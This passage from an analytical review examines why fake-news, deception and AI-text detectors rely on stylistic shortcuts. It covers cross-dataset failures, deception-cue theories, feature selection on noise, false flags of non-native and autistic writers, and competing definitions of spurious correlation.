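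Verma concludes that the network used its extra capacity to exploit the shortcut more fully. The experiment is consistent with this, but it covers only one small network, without any tuning. DistilBERT also received punctuation and digits, which the linear classifier did not. Verma treats this as an advantage for the network, but punctuation is part of house style, so it could have strengthened the shortcut. Determining whether learned features do better in general would require evidence from more models.

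### From articles to claims

The last step of the audit used LIAR, a benchmark of short political statements rated by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Verma trained each model on the whole cleaned ISOT corpus and tested it on 1,267 LIAR statements. The AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the other linear classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT, all close to chance. All three models were less accurate than answering "real" every time, which would be correct for 56% of the statements.

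This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because LIAR statements average 18 words and ISOT articles average 415. A classifier that had correctly learned, for example, that false articles seldom name their sources might be unable to apply this to a single sentence. LIAR is also hard for systems trained on it. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a survey of 248 papers on misinformation detection, lists one such system with an accuracy of 64%. The test shows that classifiers trained on ISOT cannot judge short claims, but full articles from other publishers would be a fairer test of what they learned about news.

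### Changing the facts and keeping the style

Xiao and Mayer reproduced a neural network by Nasir and colleagues that scores 99.5% on ISOT. On FA-KES, a set of 804 articles about the Syrian war, the same method scored 52%, slightly less than labelling every article true would score. Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 recent excerpts from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*, and altered half of each set by changing names, negating verbs and replacing statistics while keeping the style.

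On these half-altered sets, the network's accuracy was 51% for Reuters and 49% for the *Times*. A classifier that ignored the alterations would average 50% regardless of how it responded to style, so the network apparently could not detect them.

The evidence that the network preferred Reuters style in particular is weaker. It labelled 73% of the original Reuters excerpts and 67% of the *Times* ones as true, a difference that was not statistically significant. Xiao and Mayer infer an effect of house style from the error rates on the altered sets, but those rates are inconsistent with the accuracies. The error rates imply that the network labelled every unaltered Reuters excerpt in the mixed set as false, although it had earlier labelled most of the same collection as true.

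Problems like this can easily go unnoticed. In the survey, 60% of the papers on full articles compared their method with others but did not test it on a new dataset.

### Hand-engineered features on a second collection

Measurements such as punctuation counts and readability scores might carry over better than word counts, since they depend less on topic. *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) tested such features on two collections. The first paired each of 240 excerpts from mainstream news sites with a false version written by crowd workers imitating journalists. The second contained 100 true and 100 false celebrity stories from the web. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50 on both.

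| Features | Within crowd-written set | Within celebrity set | Trained on celebrity, tested on crowd-written | Trained on crowd-written, tested on celebrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Word categories and punctuation | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| All features | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Readability features were already at chance within the celebrity set, so their failure to transfer there is not evidence of a shortcut. The last row is more informative because the full feature set, which also includes single words, word pairs and grammatical patterns, worked about equally well within each collection but fell nearly to chance when trained on one and tested on the other.

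Changing only the subject lowered scores much less. The crowd-written dataset covers six subjects, and when Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained on five and tested on the sixth, the full feature set scored between 0.75 and 0.85. The features kept working on new subjects as long as journalists had written the true texts and crowd workers the false ones. That would be expected if the features were partly distinguishing journalists from crowd workers.

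Pérez-Rosas and colleagues favour another explanation, which their experiment cannot rule out: different kinds of deception affect language differently. Length may also have played a part, since the readability features include raw counts of characters and syllables. The crowd-written texts average about 135 words, whereas false celebrity stories average 399 and true ones 709. The classifier trained on the short texts classified almost every celebrity story as legitimate.

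Potthast and colleagues could separate an article's publisher from its truthfulness because each article in their corpus has its own rating. The corpus covers three mainstream, three left-wing and three right-wing publishers. In each round they held out one publisher of each kind, so a classifier could not do well just by recognising a familiar publisher. Their features included readability scores, sequences of common words and parts of speech, and rates of quotation and linking.

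With these features, a random forest distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream articles with 75% accuracy, compared with 51% for always answering "mainstream". When tested only on articles from hyperpartisan publishers, it distinguished fake articles (mostly false, or a mixture of true and false) from real ones with 55% accuracy, below the 61% for always answering "real".

The restriction to hyperpartisan publishers is important because only eight of the 299 fake articles came from mainstream publishers. On the full corpus, a rule that labelled every article from a hyperpartisan publisher as fake would have caught the other 291 without any information about which articles were false.

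The relationship between style and reliability may also vary by topic. *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics* (Francis, 2024) compared 41,172 articles using counts of grammatical features. The stylistic gap between credible and non-credible outlets was widest for health news and almost absent for sports. Credible outlets used a more narrative style than non-credible ones for economic news, but a less narrative style for health news. A classifier that had learned from economic news to associate narrative style with credibility would therefore adjust its predictions in the wrong direction on health news. The articles were again labelled by outlet, and there were only thirteen outlets, so some of these differences may reflect individual publishers.

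### When true and false text have the same author

If style mainly reveals who wrote a text, it should not help separate true from false when the same writer produces both. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, using language models as the writers. Their detector was a version of Grover, a neural network built to generate news and detect machine-written articles. Because Grover learns its features, a poor choice of hand-engineered ones cannot explain its failures.

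In one experiment, Grover generated answers to questions about CNN articles, and annotators labelled the answers true or false. In another, a program added and removed "not" and "no" in *New York Times* articles, reversing the meaning of some sentences. The detector was fine-tuned on examples for each task.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| False or true answers, all written by Grover | 71% |
| Answers by Grover or by humans | 83% |
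| Original articles or copies with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| Original articles or copies with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Human articles or copies with one machine-written sentence | 95% |

The detector was sensitive to small differences, since it could detect one machine-written sentence in a long article. It performed much worse when authorship no longer indicated the correct label.

Even the 71% is partly an artefact of answer length. An answer counted as false if it contained at least one false statement, so false answers were longer on average. A classifier using only length reached 56%. On false answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

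Schuster and colleagues also gave the question-answering task to two volunteers. One had only the text and got an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. The other could look things up and got 0.84. The comparison is rough with only two people, but it suggests that much of the information the detector lacked was outside the text. The language models date from 2019, and newer ones write very differently, but the difficulty would remain wherever honest and dishonest writers use the same model.

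### Reversing the link between style and label

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, looked for the same weakness by rearranging existing datasets. They sorted texts by sentiment, style (subjective or neutral), topic or perplexity, then built training data in which false texts mostly had one value of the chosen property and true texts the other. They reversed this pairing in the test data. For comparison, they also trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

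Reversing the style lowered the accuracy of DeBERTa, a pretrained neural network, on eight of 16 datasets, made no difference on five and raised it on three. On one set of altered factual statements, accuracy fell from 98% to 14%. Accuracy that far below chance means the network had learned to classify by style, which now predicted the wrong label. Reversing perplexity lowered accuracy on 14 of the 16 datasets, though sometimes only slightly.

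Wan and colleagues created the imbalance on purpose, so these falls show how readily a detector picks up a cue that is useful in training, but not how strongly that cue is tied to the label in the original datasets. Accuracy on the celebrity stories stayed at 100% when the style was reversed, which could mean that the detector used the content or that it used another shortcut.

### Style as a way to find unreliable outlets

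The main reply to this criticism is that a detector can be useful without judging whether individual articles are true. Fact-checkers can read only a small part of what appears online, and a program that picks out pages from unreliable outlets could help them decide where to start. Castelo, Almeida and colleagues (2019), in *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages*, designed a classifier for this purpose. It combines about 160 features of style, readability and page layout, including the number of advertisements, and leaves out words that identify a topic.

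They compared their classifier with a system modelled on Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' full feature set, which includes single words and word pairs. When they trained on celebrity news and tested on election news, or the reverse, their classifier's accuracy was between 0.60 and 0.70, against 0.51 to 0.59 for the other system. This is evidence that some cues of style and layout carry over between topics better than vocabulary does.

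The result is less clear for outlets that a classifier has never seen. Castelo and colleagues also built a corpus of 14,240 political pages from 137 sites, labelled each page by its site, and reached an accuracy of 83%. They took up to 32 pages a year from each site and didn't keep sites separate when splitting the pages, so the classifier could have recognised many of the sites in the test. Potthast and colleagues' 75% accuracy on held-out publishers is better evidence for unseen outlets. Their classifier also recognised 74% of left-wing articles as hyperpartisan after training only on right-wing and mainstream ones, which suggests that hyperpartisan publishers of opposite politics share a style.

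Potthast and colleagues propose such a classifier as a first filter. By their figures, it flags 89% of hyperpartisan articles and 38% of mainstream ones. If it flags true and false hyperpartisan articles equally often, it would flag about 1,030 of the corpus's 1,627 articles, including about 262 of the 299 fake ones. Fact-checkers would have 37% fewer articles to read, but they would miss one fake article in eight, and about three-quarters of the flagged articles would not be fake.

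Using style in this way assumes that new unreliable outlets write like the known ones, and that most false stories come from such outlets rather than from publishers with a conventional style. People must also check the flagged articles before anyone removes or demotes them, because many will be accurate. Finally, writers must not change their style to avoid detection. Potthast and colleagues presume that writers have little control over their style, but in the one article-level study in Xiao and Mayer's survey that tested deliberate evasion, accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

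## How the practitioner's assumptions enter the features

Before training starts, the practitioner decides which measurements of a text the classifier will receive. The third premise is that people pick measurements because they separate the classes in the data at hand. Practitioners' assumptions also enter earlier, through theories of how liars or machines write and a preference for properties that a program can easily count. Deception research is a good test of such theories because many of its features come from psychology rather than from the datasets.

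### Theories of how liars write

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, trace the usual cues to five theories.

| Theory | Claim | Expected in deceptive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Inventing a story takes effort, so liars keep it simple | Shorter sentences, fewer words such as "but" and "except" |
| Self-preservation | Liars distance themselves from the lie | Fewer uses of "I" and "my", more of "he" and "they" |
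| Reality monitoring | Real memories contain more sensory detail than invented ones | Fewer words such as "saw" and "heard", fewer times and places |
| Verifiability | Liars avoid details that someone could check | Fewer names, places and dates |
| Information manipulation | Liars leave things out or stay vague | More general and ambiguous terms |

To turn these ideas into features, researchers often use LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that sorts words into categories such as self-reference or emotion and measures how often each category occurs. Velutharambath and Klinger (2023), in *UNIDECOR*, applied it to 14 public English datasets with 164,085 texts, including product reviews, opinion essays, court testimony and messages from strategy games. For each feature they calculated the point-biserial correlation with the label:

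r = (m₁ − m₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here m₁ and m₀ are the feature's means in truthful and deceptive texts, s is its standard deviation over all the texts, and p is the share of truthful ones. If the classes are the same size, r is half the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations, so a correlation of 0.15 means a gap of 0.3 standard deviations.

Eighteen features reached a correlation of 0.15 with deception in at least three datasets, but none was a consistent cue across all datasets. The word "I" was more common in deceptive texts in eight of the 14 datasets, contrary to the prediction that liars avoid it. Its strongest correlation in the predicted direction was 0.39, in a set of Amazon book reviews. Words for thinking, such as "believe", were rarer in lies, as predicted, in only two datasets (correlations of 0.17 and 0.07). The prediction that liars refer more to other people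 had more support, holding in a substantial number of datasets.

Velutharambath and Klinger suggest that cues vary because lies have different goals and stakes. Differences in how the texts were collected could also explain the variation. In one well-known set of hotel reviews, the truthful reviews came from TripAdvisor and the deceptive ones from paid crowd workers. The two groups of reviews could therefore differ in their use of "I" because travellers and crowd workers write differently.

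Velutharambath and colleagues avoided this problem by having the same people write both kinds of text. They counted a text as deceptive if its author did not believe the claim it argued for, whether or not the claim was true. Each participant read ten statements, such as "Camels store fat in their hump", chose the one they believed most strongly and explained why. They then wrote one argument for the statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that their answers would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive. In an older German set of 1,031 texts, people argued for a given statement and reported their belief in it only afterwards.

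No cue correlated significantly with deception in any of the three sets, and classifiers built on the cues scored close to chance. On DecOp, an older dataset of true and false opinions about subjects such as abortion and euthanasia, the same kinds of classifier reached F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.8. DecOp's participants also wrote both kinds of text, so differences between authors cannot explain the higher scores. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that regularities in the data explain them, but people may also lie differently about their moral convictions than about factual topics such as camels.

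The result doesn't rule out weak cues, because with roughly a hundred features and 800 texts, a correlation would have to reach about 0.12 to be significant after correction for multiple tests. The participants also had little at stake. They wrote arguments rather than accounts of events, so the experiment provides little evidence about reality monitoring, which concerns memories.

Some of the theories may hold only in certain cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used "I" less, while liars from collectivist cultures used it more. People writing in a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, even when telling the truth. A classifier that uses simplicity as a sign of lying would wrongly flag their truthful accounts.

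### A narrower theory that worked better

A theory of one kind of lie has had more success. Yao, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Online Deception Detection Refueled by Real World Data Collection*, studied paid fake reviews on Amazon. They reasoned that paid reviewers want to sell a product they haven't used and to finish quickly, so their reviews should contain advertising phrases, words from the product's title and simple sentences. Deceptive reviews did have shorter sentences, averaging 17.8 words against 20.9 in genuine ones.

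Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on one group of products, such as books, and tested them on three other groups. The figures below are averages over four such runs. "Grammar" means patterns of sentence structure and parts of speech, without the words themselves.

| Features | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 29% | 73% | 42% |
| Grammar, advertising and sentence complexity | 42% | 59% | 49% |
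| Grammar, with extra training reviews | 44% | 57% | 50% |
| Grammar, advertising and sentence complexity, with extra training reviews | 52% | 65% | 58% |

Within one product group, single words were the best of the basic features, with an F1 of 84%. On new products, the theory-based features had a higher F1 than single words. This comparison is not decisive, because the theory-based features had higher recall but lower precision, and a lower cut-off for the word-based classifier might have given it an equal F1. The last two rows are better evidence, because adding the advertising and complexity features raised both recall and precision when the training data included extra reviews from assorted products.

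The theory did not fit every paid reviewer equally well. Yao and colleagues picked out four prolific reviewers. Two wrote short sentences with many advertising words, and two wrote longer sentences about personal feelings. A classifier trained on one type had F1 scores as low as 30% on the other, compared with 70% to 80% on the same type. At least one feature also drew on observation, because Yao and colleagues had noticed that many of the fake reviews repeated the product's name.

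### What a program can count

Even with a sound theory, the practitioner still has to choose how to turn it into a number. The theory that liars distance themselves, for example, becomes a count of the word "I", which does not distinguish "I think" in an opinion essay from "I slept badly" in a hotel review. The count is easy to make but may have little to do with psychological distance.

Ideas about machine writing had the same problem. Edward Tian recounts in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* that his detector GPTZero gained half a million users in its first week in January 2023. GPTZero popularised two measurements. Perplexity is supposed to be low in machine-written text because language models favour probable words, and "burstiness" is supposed to be low because machines write more evenly than people. The University of Nicosia's blog post *Perplexity and Burstiness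 in AI and Human Writing* (April 2023) told readers without the right software that human intuition would "work in a pinch".

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of burstiness. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, define it as the standard deviation of sentence length divided by the mean. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) uses the variance of the sentences' perplexities. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the standard deviation by the mean, as Chambers and Kelley do, but applies this to how often each word occurs, which measures how unevenly a text uses its vocabulary.

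These definitions can give different values for the same text. The earlier example about the mayor has sentences of 5 and 15 words, so its burstiness by sentence length is 5 / 10 = 0.5. Measured by word counts, it is about 0.9, mainly because "the" occurs six times. Putting a full stop after every fifth word would reduce the first value to zero and leave the second unchanged.

Chambers and Kelley ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019, then checked which properties of a post predicted its score. Posts with higher perplexity tended to score lower, as expected, but variation in sentence length had no significant effect. This direct test gives little support to the popular idea that varied sentence length protects human writers from false accusations. However, it covered only one old detector, and it does not show whether people and machines differ in how much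 they vary sentence length.

GPTZero stopped using perplexity and burstiness in autumn 2023, when it moved to a neural network. According to GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, they were only two of several features even before then.

### Choosing features after looking at the data

Assumptions enter in a third way when the practitioner looks at labelled examples and keeps whatever features separate them. This can produce excellent scores from pure noise. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the standard demonstration in *The Elements of Statistical Learning*. They simulate 50 cases in two equal classes, each with 5,000 random numbers as features. The features are unrelated to the labels, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%.

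An analyst now keeps the 100 features that correlate most strongly with the labels across all 50 cases. The analyst runs cross-validation only after this selection, using a classifier that gives each case the label of the most similar training case. The average error is about 3%.

The analyst's mistake was to let the held-out cases influence the choice of features. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random feature and the labels has a standard deviation of about 1/√50 = 0.14. The best 100 of 5,000 features are the most extreme 2%, so each has a correlation stronger than about 0.33 by chance. These correlations were calculated from all 50 cases, including those the analyst later holds out. If the analyst instead repeats the selection within each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training cases, the estimated error returns to about 50%.

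Christophe Ambroise and Geoffrey McLachlan drew attention to this mistake in cancer research in 2002. Researchers had reported that they could classify tumour samples with almost no errors using the activity of just a few genes out of thousands. When Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two published datasets and repeated the gene selection within each round of cross-validation, the error for small sets of genes was no longer zero.

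Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken extended this worry to researchers who run only one analysis. In their "garden of forking paths", each choice seems reasonable once the researcher has seen the data, but other data would have led to other choices. For example, a researcher who notices few semicolons in a sample of machine-written texts might test only semicolons, but with a different sample might have noticed and tested dashes instead. A significance test that assumes the plan was fixed in advance will then overstate the evidence, even if the researcher never deliberately searched for a good result.

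In *Generative AI Detection Using Simple Feature Selection and SVM*, Larson (2025) used both theory and inspection of the data to choose features for an entry to PAN 2025, a competition in detecting machine-written text. Larson began with published claims that people use a more varied vocabulary and more punctuation than language models. Larson dropped type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety, after a plot showed heavy overlap between human and machine text. Larson then tried up to 1,000 words and word pairs and kept the top 40, and kept 15 of 153 punctuation patterns. The entry's average score across five measures fell from 94.9 on the validation set to 81.4 on the competition's test set, below the 85.6 of the organisers' best baseline.

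The training set was too large for lucky features to explain this fall, as they did in the simulation. With 23,707 texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only about 0.0065. The baseline, which used weighted word counts, also fell. It lost about 12 points from its reported score of 98, apparently on the validation set, while Larson's entry lost 13.5. The test texts were probably harder for both.

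Larson's choices could still reflect an artefact. The selected words include "he", "her", "had" and "said", and the punctuation patterns include a question mark before a closing quotation mark, all of which are typical of stories with dialogue. The benchmark mixes essays, news and fiction. If its human-written texts included more fiction than its machine-written ones, features chosen by inspection would tend to be marks of fiction. Larson doesn't report the genres for each class.

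Repeating the selection within each round would remove features that look good by chance, but not those that reflect a quirk of genre or provenance, because the held-out texts share that quirk. People do choose features for separating the classes at hand, as the third premise states, but in large text collections the main danger is artefacts rather than chance.

### How predictability counted against non-native writers

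The assumption that predictable writing comes from machines did the most visible harm to people writing in a second language. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven popular detectors on 91 essays by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the TOEFL essays, which had low perplexity. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

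Learners of a language often rely on common words, which a language model predicts easily. Designers who treated predictability as a sign of machine writing in effect assumed that all people write with the vocabulary of fluent native speakers.

The two groups of essays also differed in the writers' ages and the tasks, so the gap alone does not prove that vocabulary was the cause. To test this, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, in a study reprinted as a chapter of *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The detectors then flagged significantly fewer of these essays as machine-written, even though a machine had edited them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays had the opposite effect.

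In Czech, the link between learners and predictable writing is reversed. Al Ali and colleagues found a typical perplexity of about 32 for essays by non-native speakers and 24 for essays by native schoolchildren. Spelling and grammar mistakes make a text harder to predict, and Czech's complex word endings give learners many chances to make them. None of the three kinds of detector in the study was consistently biased against non-native speakers.

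### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer commercial detectors do much better than those of 2023, though not equally well on every kind of writing. Al Ali and colleagues ran one of them, Plagramme, on Liang and colleagues' essays. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. Its scores barely correlated with perplexity, so something else must explain the remaining gap. Both sets of essays are public, and if the company trained on them, its detector might do worse on new essays by learners.

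The best-known commercial detectors now rarely flag unaided scientific writing as AI-generated. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 abstracts. The paper does not break this result down by native language, but the result limits how high the rate for non-native authors could be. Even if only a tenth of the abstracts had non-native authors, and the one error was among them, their rate would be 0.2%. This low false-alarm rate came with many missed detections, as Pangram failed to flag between 26.5% and 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts, depending on the field.

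*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) describes Liang and colleagues' dataset as small and cites later work in which carefully developed detectors were not necessarily biased against non-native writers.

Freely available detectors vary far more. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on 135,389 documents that non-native writers had sent to an English editing service, both before and after a native speaker edited them. The table shows the share of documents from 2018 to 2022 that each of six detectors flagged. Park and colleagues treat these documents as human-written.

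| Detector | Main signal | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | How predictable each word is | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability, compared with alternative wording | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability, compared across language models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Learned features | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Learned features | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| MAGE | Learned features | 16.7% | 7.6% |

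The extreme rates are hard to interpret. Park and colleagues rescaled every detector's output and used a single cut-off for all 13, so a rate of 100% may reflect a bad cut-off. They also had no comparable documents by native writers, so the rates do not measure bias against non-native writers. The effect of editing is better evidence of sensitivity to style, because the author and the content stay the same. When the English was improved, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more documents and MAGE flagged fewer. Correcting mistakes makes a text more predictable, which could explain the increase for Fast-DetectGPT.

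Writers who use AI to correct their English face a different risk. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015, and neither detector flagged any of them. After a language model had rewritten the same abstracts to improve the prose, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Some of the wording in these abstracts did come from a machine, but it would be unfair for a university to treat the flags as proof that the ideas did too. Karr and colleagues did not test non-native writers separately, but such writers have more reason to ask for help with their English.

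Other groups may also face more false alarms. In Chambers and Kelley's experiment, the 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. Posts from the autism forums had slightly higher perplexity, so predictability does not explain the difference.

### Whether anyone can avoid such assumptions

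Defenders of hand-engineered features can reply that every method of learning needs assumptions. Take five yes-or-no features, which allow 32 combinations, and a training set that covers 20 of them. There are 2¹² = 4,096 rules that label those 20 correctly and differ only on the other 12. Half of these rules label any given unseen combination "fake" and half label it "real". The examples alone cannot determine which label is right, so the method needs an assumption that favours some rules over others. Logistic regression, for instance, assumes that a weighted sum of the features is enough to predict the label.

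A person's involvement in designing features is a flaw only when their assumptions fail where people will use the classifier. Yao and colleagues' theory of paid reviews held across several kinds of product, but the theory that liars avoid "I" failed in more than half of the datasets that Velutharambath and Klinger examined.

Human choices still shape the features when a neural network learns them, because someone selects the training data. Al Ali and colleagues trained a network to detect AI-generated Czech text, using published texts, mostly news and magazines, and imitations by GPT-4o. It was more than 99% accurate on held-out texts of the same kind, but it wrongly flagged 66% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT as AI-generated. A simple word-based classifier trained on the same data flagged 80% of them.

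The network also relied on non-breaking spaces, which no one had chosen as a feature. It correctly labelled 71.6% of essays by native schoolchildren, but only 42.4% after Al Ali and colleagues replaced these spaces with ordinary ones. Non-breaking spaces did not occur in the training data, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate rare symbols with human writers.

When features are named, outsiders know what to test. Liang and colleagues could suspect perplexity, measure it and change the vocabulary to see what happened. Al Ali and colleagues tested Plagramme by comparing its scores with perplexity, but outsiders have to guess which features it uses. Perplexity did not explain why Plagramme still flags 23.1% of the TOEFL essays, and the reason remains unknown. Even when a feature is named, outsiders can't tell from the name whom it will disadvantage. Liang and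 colleagues had to run the detectors on essays by non-native writers to find that out.

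## When a correlation counts as spurious

Calling a stylistic feature a shortcut assumes that its correlation with the label is spurious, but researchers use "spurious" in different ways. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other, for example because a third factor affects both. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 machine-learning papers on the subject, and only 12 relied on causation. Researchers more often objected that a correlation would not generalise (44% of papers) or was irrelevant to the task (36%). Some objected that it was harmful (28%) or that a person would not use it (18%).

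Four definitions of a spurious correlation are relevant to stylistic features. Three difficult examples count as spurious under some of these definitions but not others: a photo classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them, an inference classifier that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, and a detector that uses an essay's paragraph count to predict whether a machine wrote it.

### Statistical: any single feature that predicts the label

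Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose the broadest definition. They call a task a competency problem if no single feature should carry any information about the label. In such a task, a feature is spurious if

P(y | xᵢ) ≠ 1 / |Y|

where xᵢ is the presence of one feature (usually a word), y is a label and |Y| is the number of labels. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually appears in favourable ones, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark. A program that counts "amazing" has learned how reviewers tend to write, and may have learned little about how words combine into meanings.

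Under this definition "not" is spurious, because its presence makes contradiction more likely than the other two labels. The definition is meant for language understanding, so it fits the other two examples less well. For photographs, it would treat udders as spurious as well as grass, because an udder is a single feature that makes "cow" more likely. For essays, it would treat paragraph count and every other stylistic feature as spurious. Stylometry depends on individual measurements being informative about the author.

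### Causal: the label does not depend on the feature

On the causal definition, a feature is spurious if

P(y | xᵢ) ≠ P(y), but Y(xᵢ = a) = Y(xᵢ = b) for every example

where Y(xᵢ = a) is the label that an example would have if someone set the feature to the value a and left everything else alone. The second half of the condition is called counterfactual invariance. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) applies the same idea to classifiers, whose predictions should not change when someone alters only an irrelevant property of the input.

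Grass is clearly spurious here, because a cow on sand is still a cow. "Not" is different. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Without "not", the contradiction disappears. They describe such features with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when someone replaces the feature with something else that fits.
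- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with another label produces the label in question.

The word "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency for contradiction. A director's name in a film review is low in both. A good classifier should therefore ignore the name but use "not" along with the rest of the sentence. However, part of the correlation between "not" and contradiction comes from crowd workers' habit of negating the premise, so a classifier can still give the word too much weight.

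Paragraph count needs a different test. Merging an essay's paragraphs does not change who wrote it, but neither does any other edit to its style, so under the condition above every stylistic feature would be spurious. Here the label affects the text, so it is more useful to ask whether the count would have been different if a machine had answered the same prompt and someone had stored the answer in the same way. Eisenstein (2022) notes in *Informativeness and Invariance* that the definition can be reversed like this.

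The correlation between paragraph count and authorship is probably partly spurious. Language models may well divide text into paragraphs differently from people, but Pudasaini and colleagues counted every non-empty stretch of text between line breaks as a paragraph. A book stored with a break at the end of each printed line would therefore have as many "paragraphs" as lines, whoever wrote it.

A correlation can be spurious even if the label causes the feature. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of spurious correlation. A hidden common cause can affect both feature and label, the selection of examples can favour certain combinations, or the label itself can generate an irrelevant mark. They imitated the third by inserting throughout each text a word that usually matched the label. Similarly, if a program added an invisible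 character to every machine-written file, the label would cause the character, but not in the way a detector's designer intended.

### Informative features and invariant features

A correlation can be spurious under the statistical definition but not the causal one, or the reverse. Eisenstein shows this with a small grammar that generates restaurant reviews. The table gives the expected number of each review in a set of 100, for one choice of the grammar's probabilities.

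| Review | Opinion | Pizza | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The … was delicious" | positive | 20 | 5 |
| "The … wasn't disappointing" | positive | 20 | 5 |
| "The … wasn't delicious" | negative | 5 | 20 |
| "The … was disappointing" | negative | 5 | 20 |

Of the 50 pizza reviews, 40 are positive, so the word "pizza" raises the probability of a positive label from 0.5 to 0.8. This correlation is spurious because replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any review changes neither the opinion nor the label.

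By contrast, "wasn't" appears in 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, so it carries no information by itself, yet changing it to "was" reverses the opinion in every review that contains it. The same is true of "delicious". A dataset builder who checked single words would flag neither, but a classifier needs both to determine whether the reviewer liked the food.

The balance in this table depends on how often the reviews use negation. If only one in ten did, 90% of the reviews containing "delicious" would be positive, and the word would count as spurious under the statistical definition. Eisenstein concludes that a larger grammar would almost never satisfy all the conditions needed to make every word uninformative.

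### Does the statistical definition rule out too much?

The main objection to the statistical definition is that nearly every word correlates with some label. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, trained BERT, a pretrained neural network, on reviews reduced to very common words such as "and", "of" and "the", in shuffled order. The network still distinguished favourable from unfavourable reviews with 69% accuracy on the film site IMDB and 77% on the business-review site Yelp. Guessing would give 50% on either.

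Combinations of words can also correlate spuriously with a label. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word occurs once with each label, so no single word is informative. A classifier could still memorise the four pairs, and would then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". If informative pairs were ruled out as well, the same argument would apply to triples. If no combination of words up to the length of the longest document were informative, there would be nothing left to learn.

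They add that some of these correlations are useful knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that the recipient is happy.

It is hard to say how weak a correlation must be before we can ignore it. Gardner and colleagues applied a significance test to 28,000 words in the SNLI inference dataset and found that a very large number, including "for" and "to", were significantly correlated with a label. But the test measures the strength of the evidence for a correlation, which grows with the size of the dataset. Suppose the writers of a two-label dataset discard one in ten of the examples that would pair a certain word with the negative label. The positive share of examples with that word rises only from 50% to 52.6%, but by the test's standard formula, the correlation would be significant at an equally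 strict threshold once the word had occurred about 9,000 times.

Weak correlations can still affect a classifier. Gardner and colleagues took a network trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. They compared the 50 words most strongly tied to each label with the 50 least tied to it. The network's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the strongly tied words. Real examples are never one word long, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

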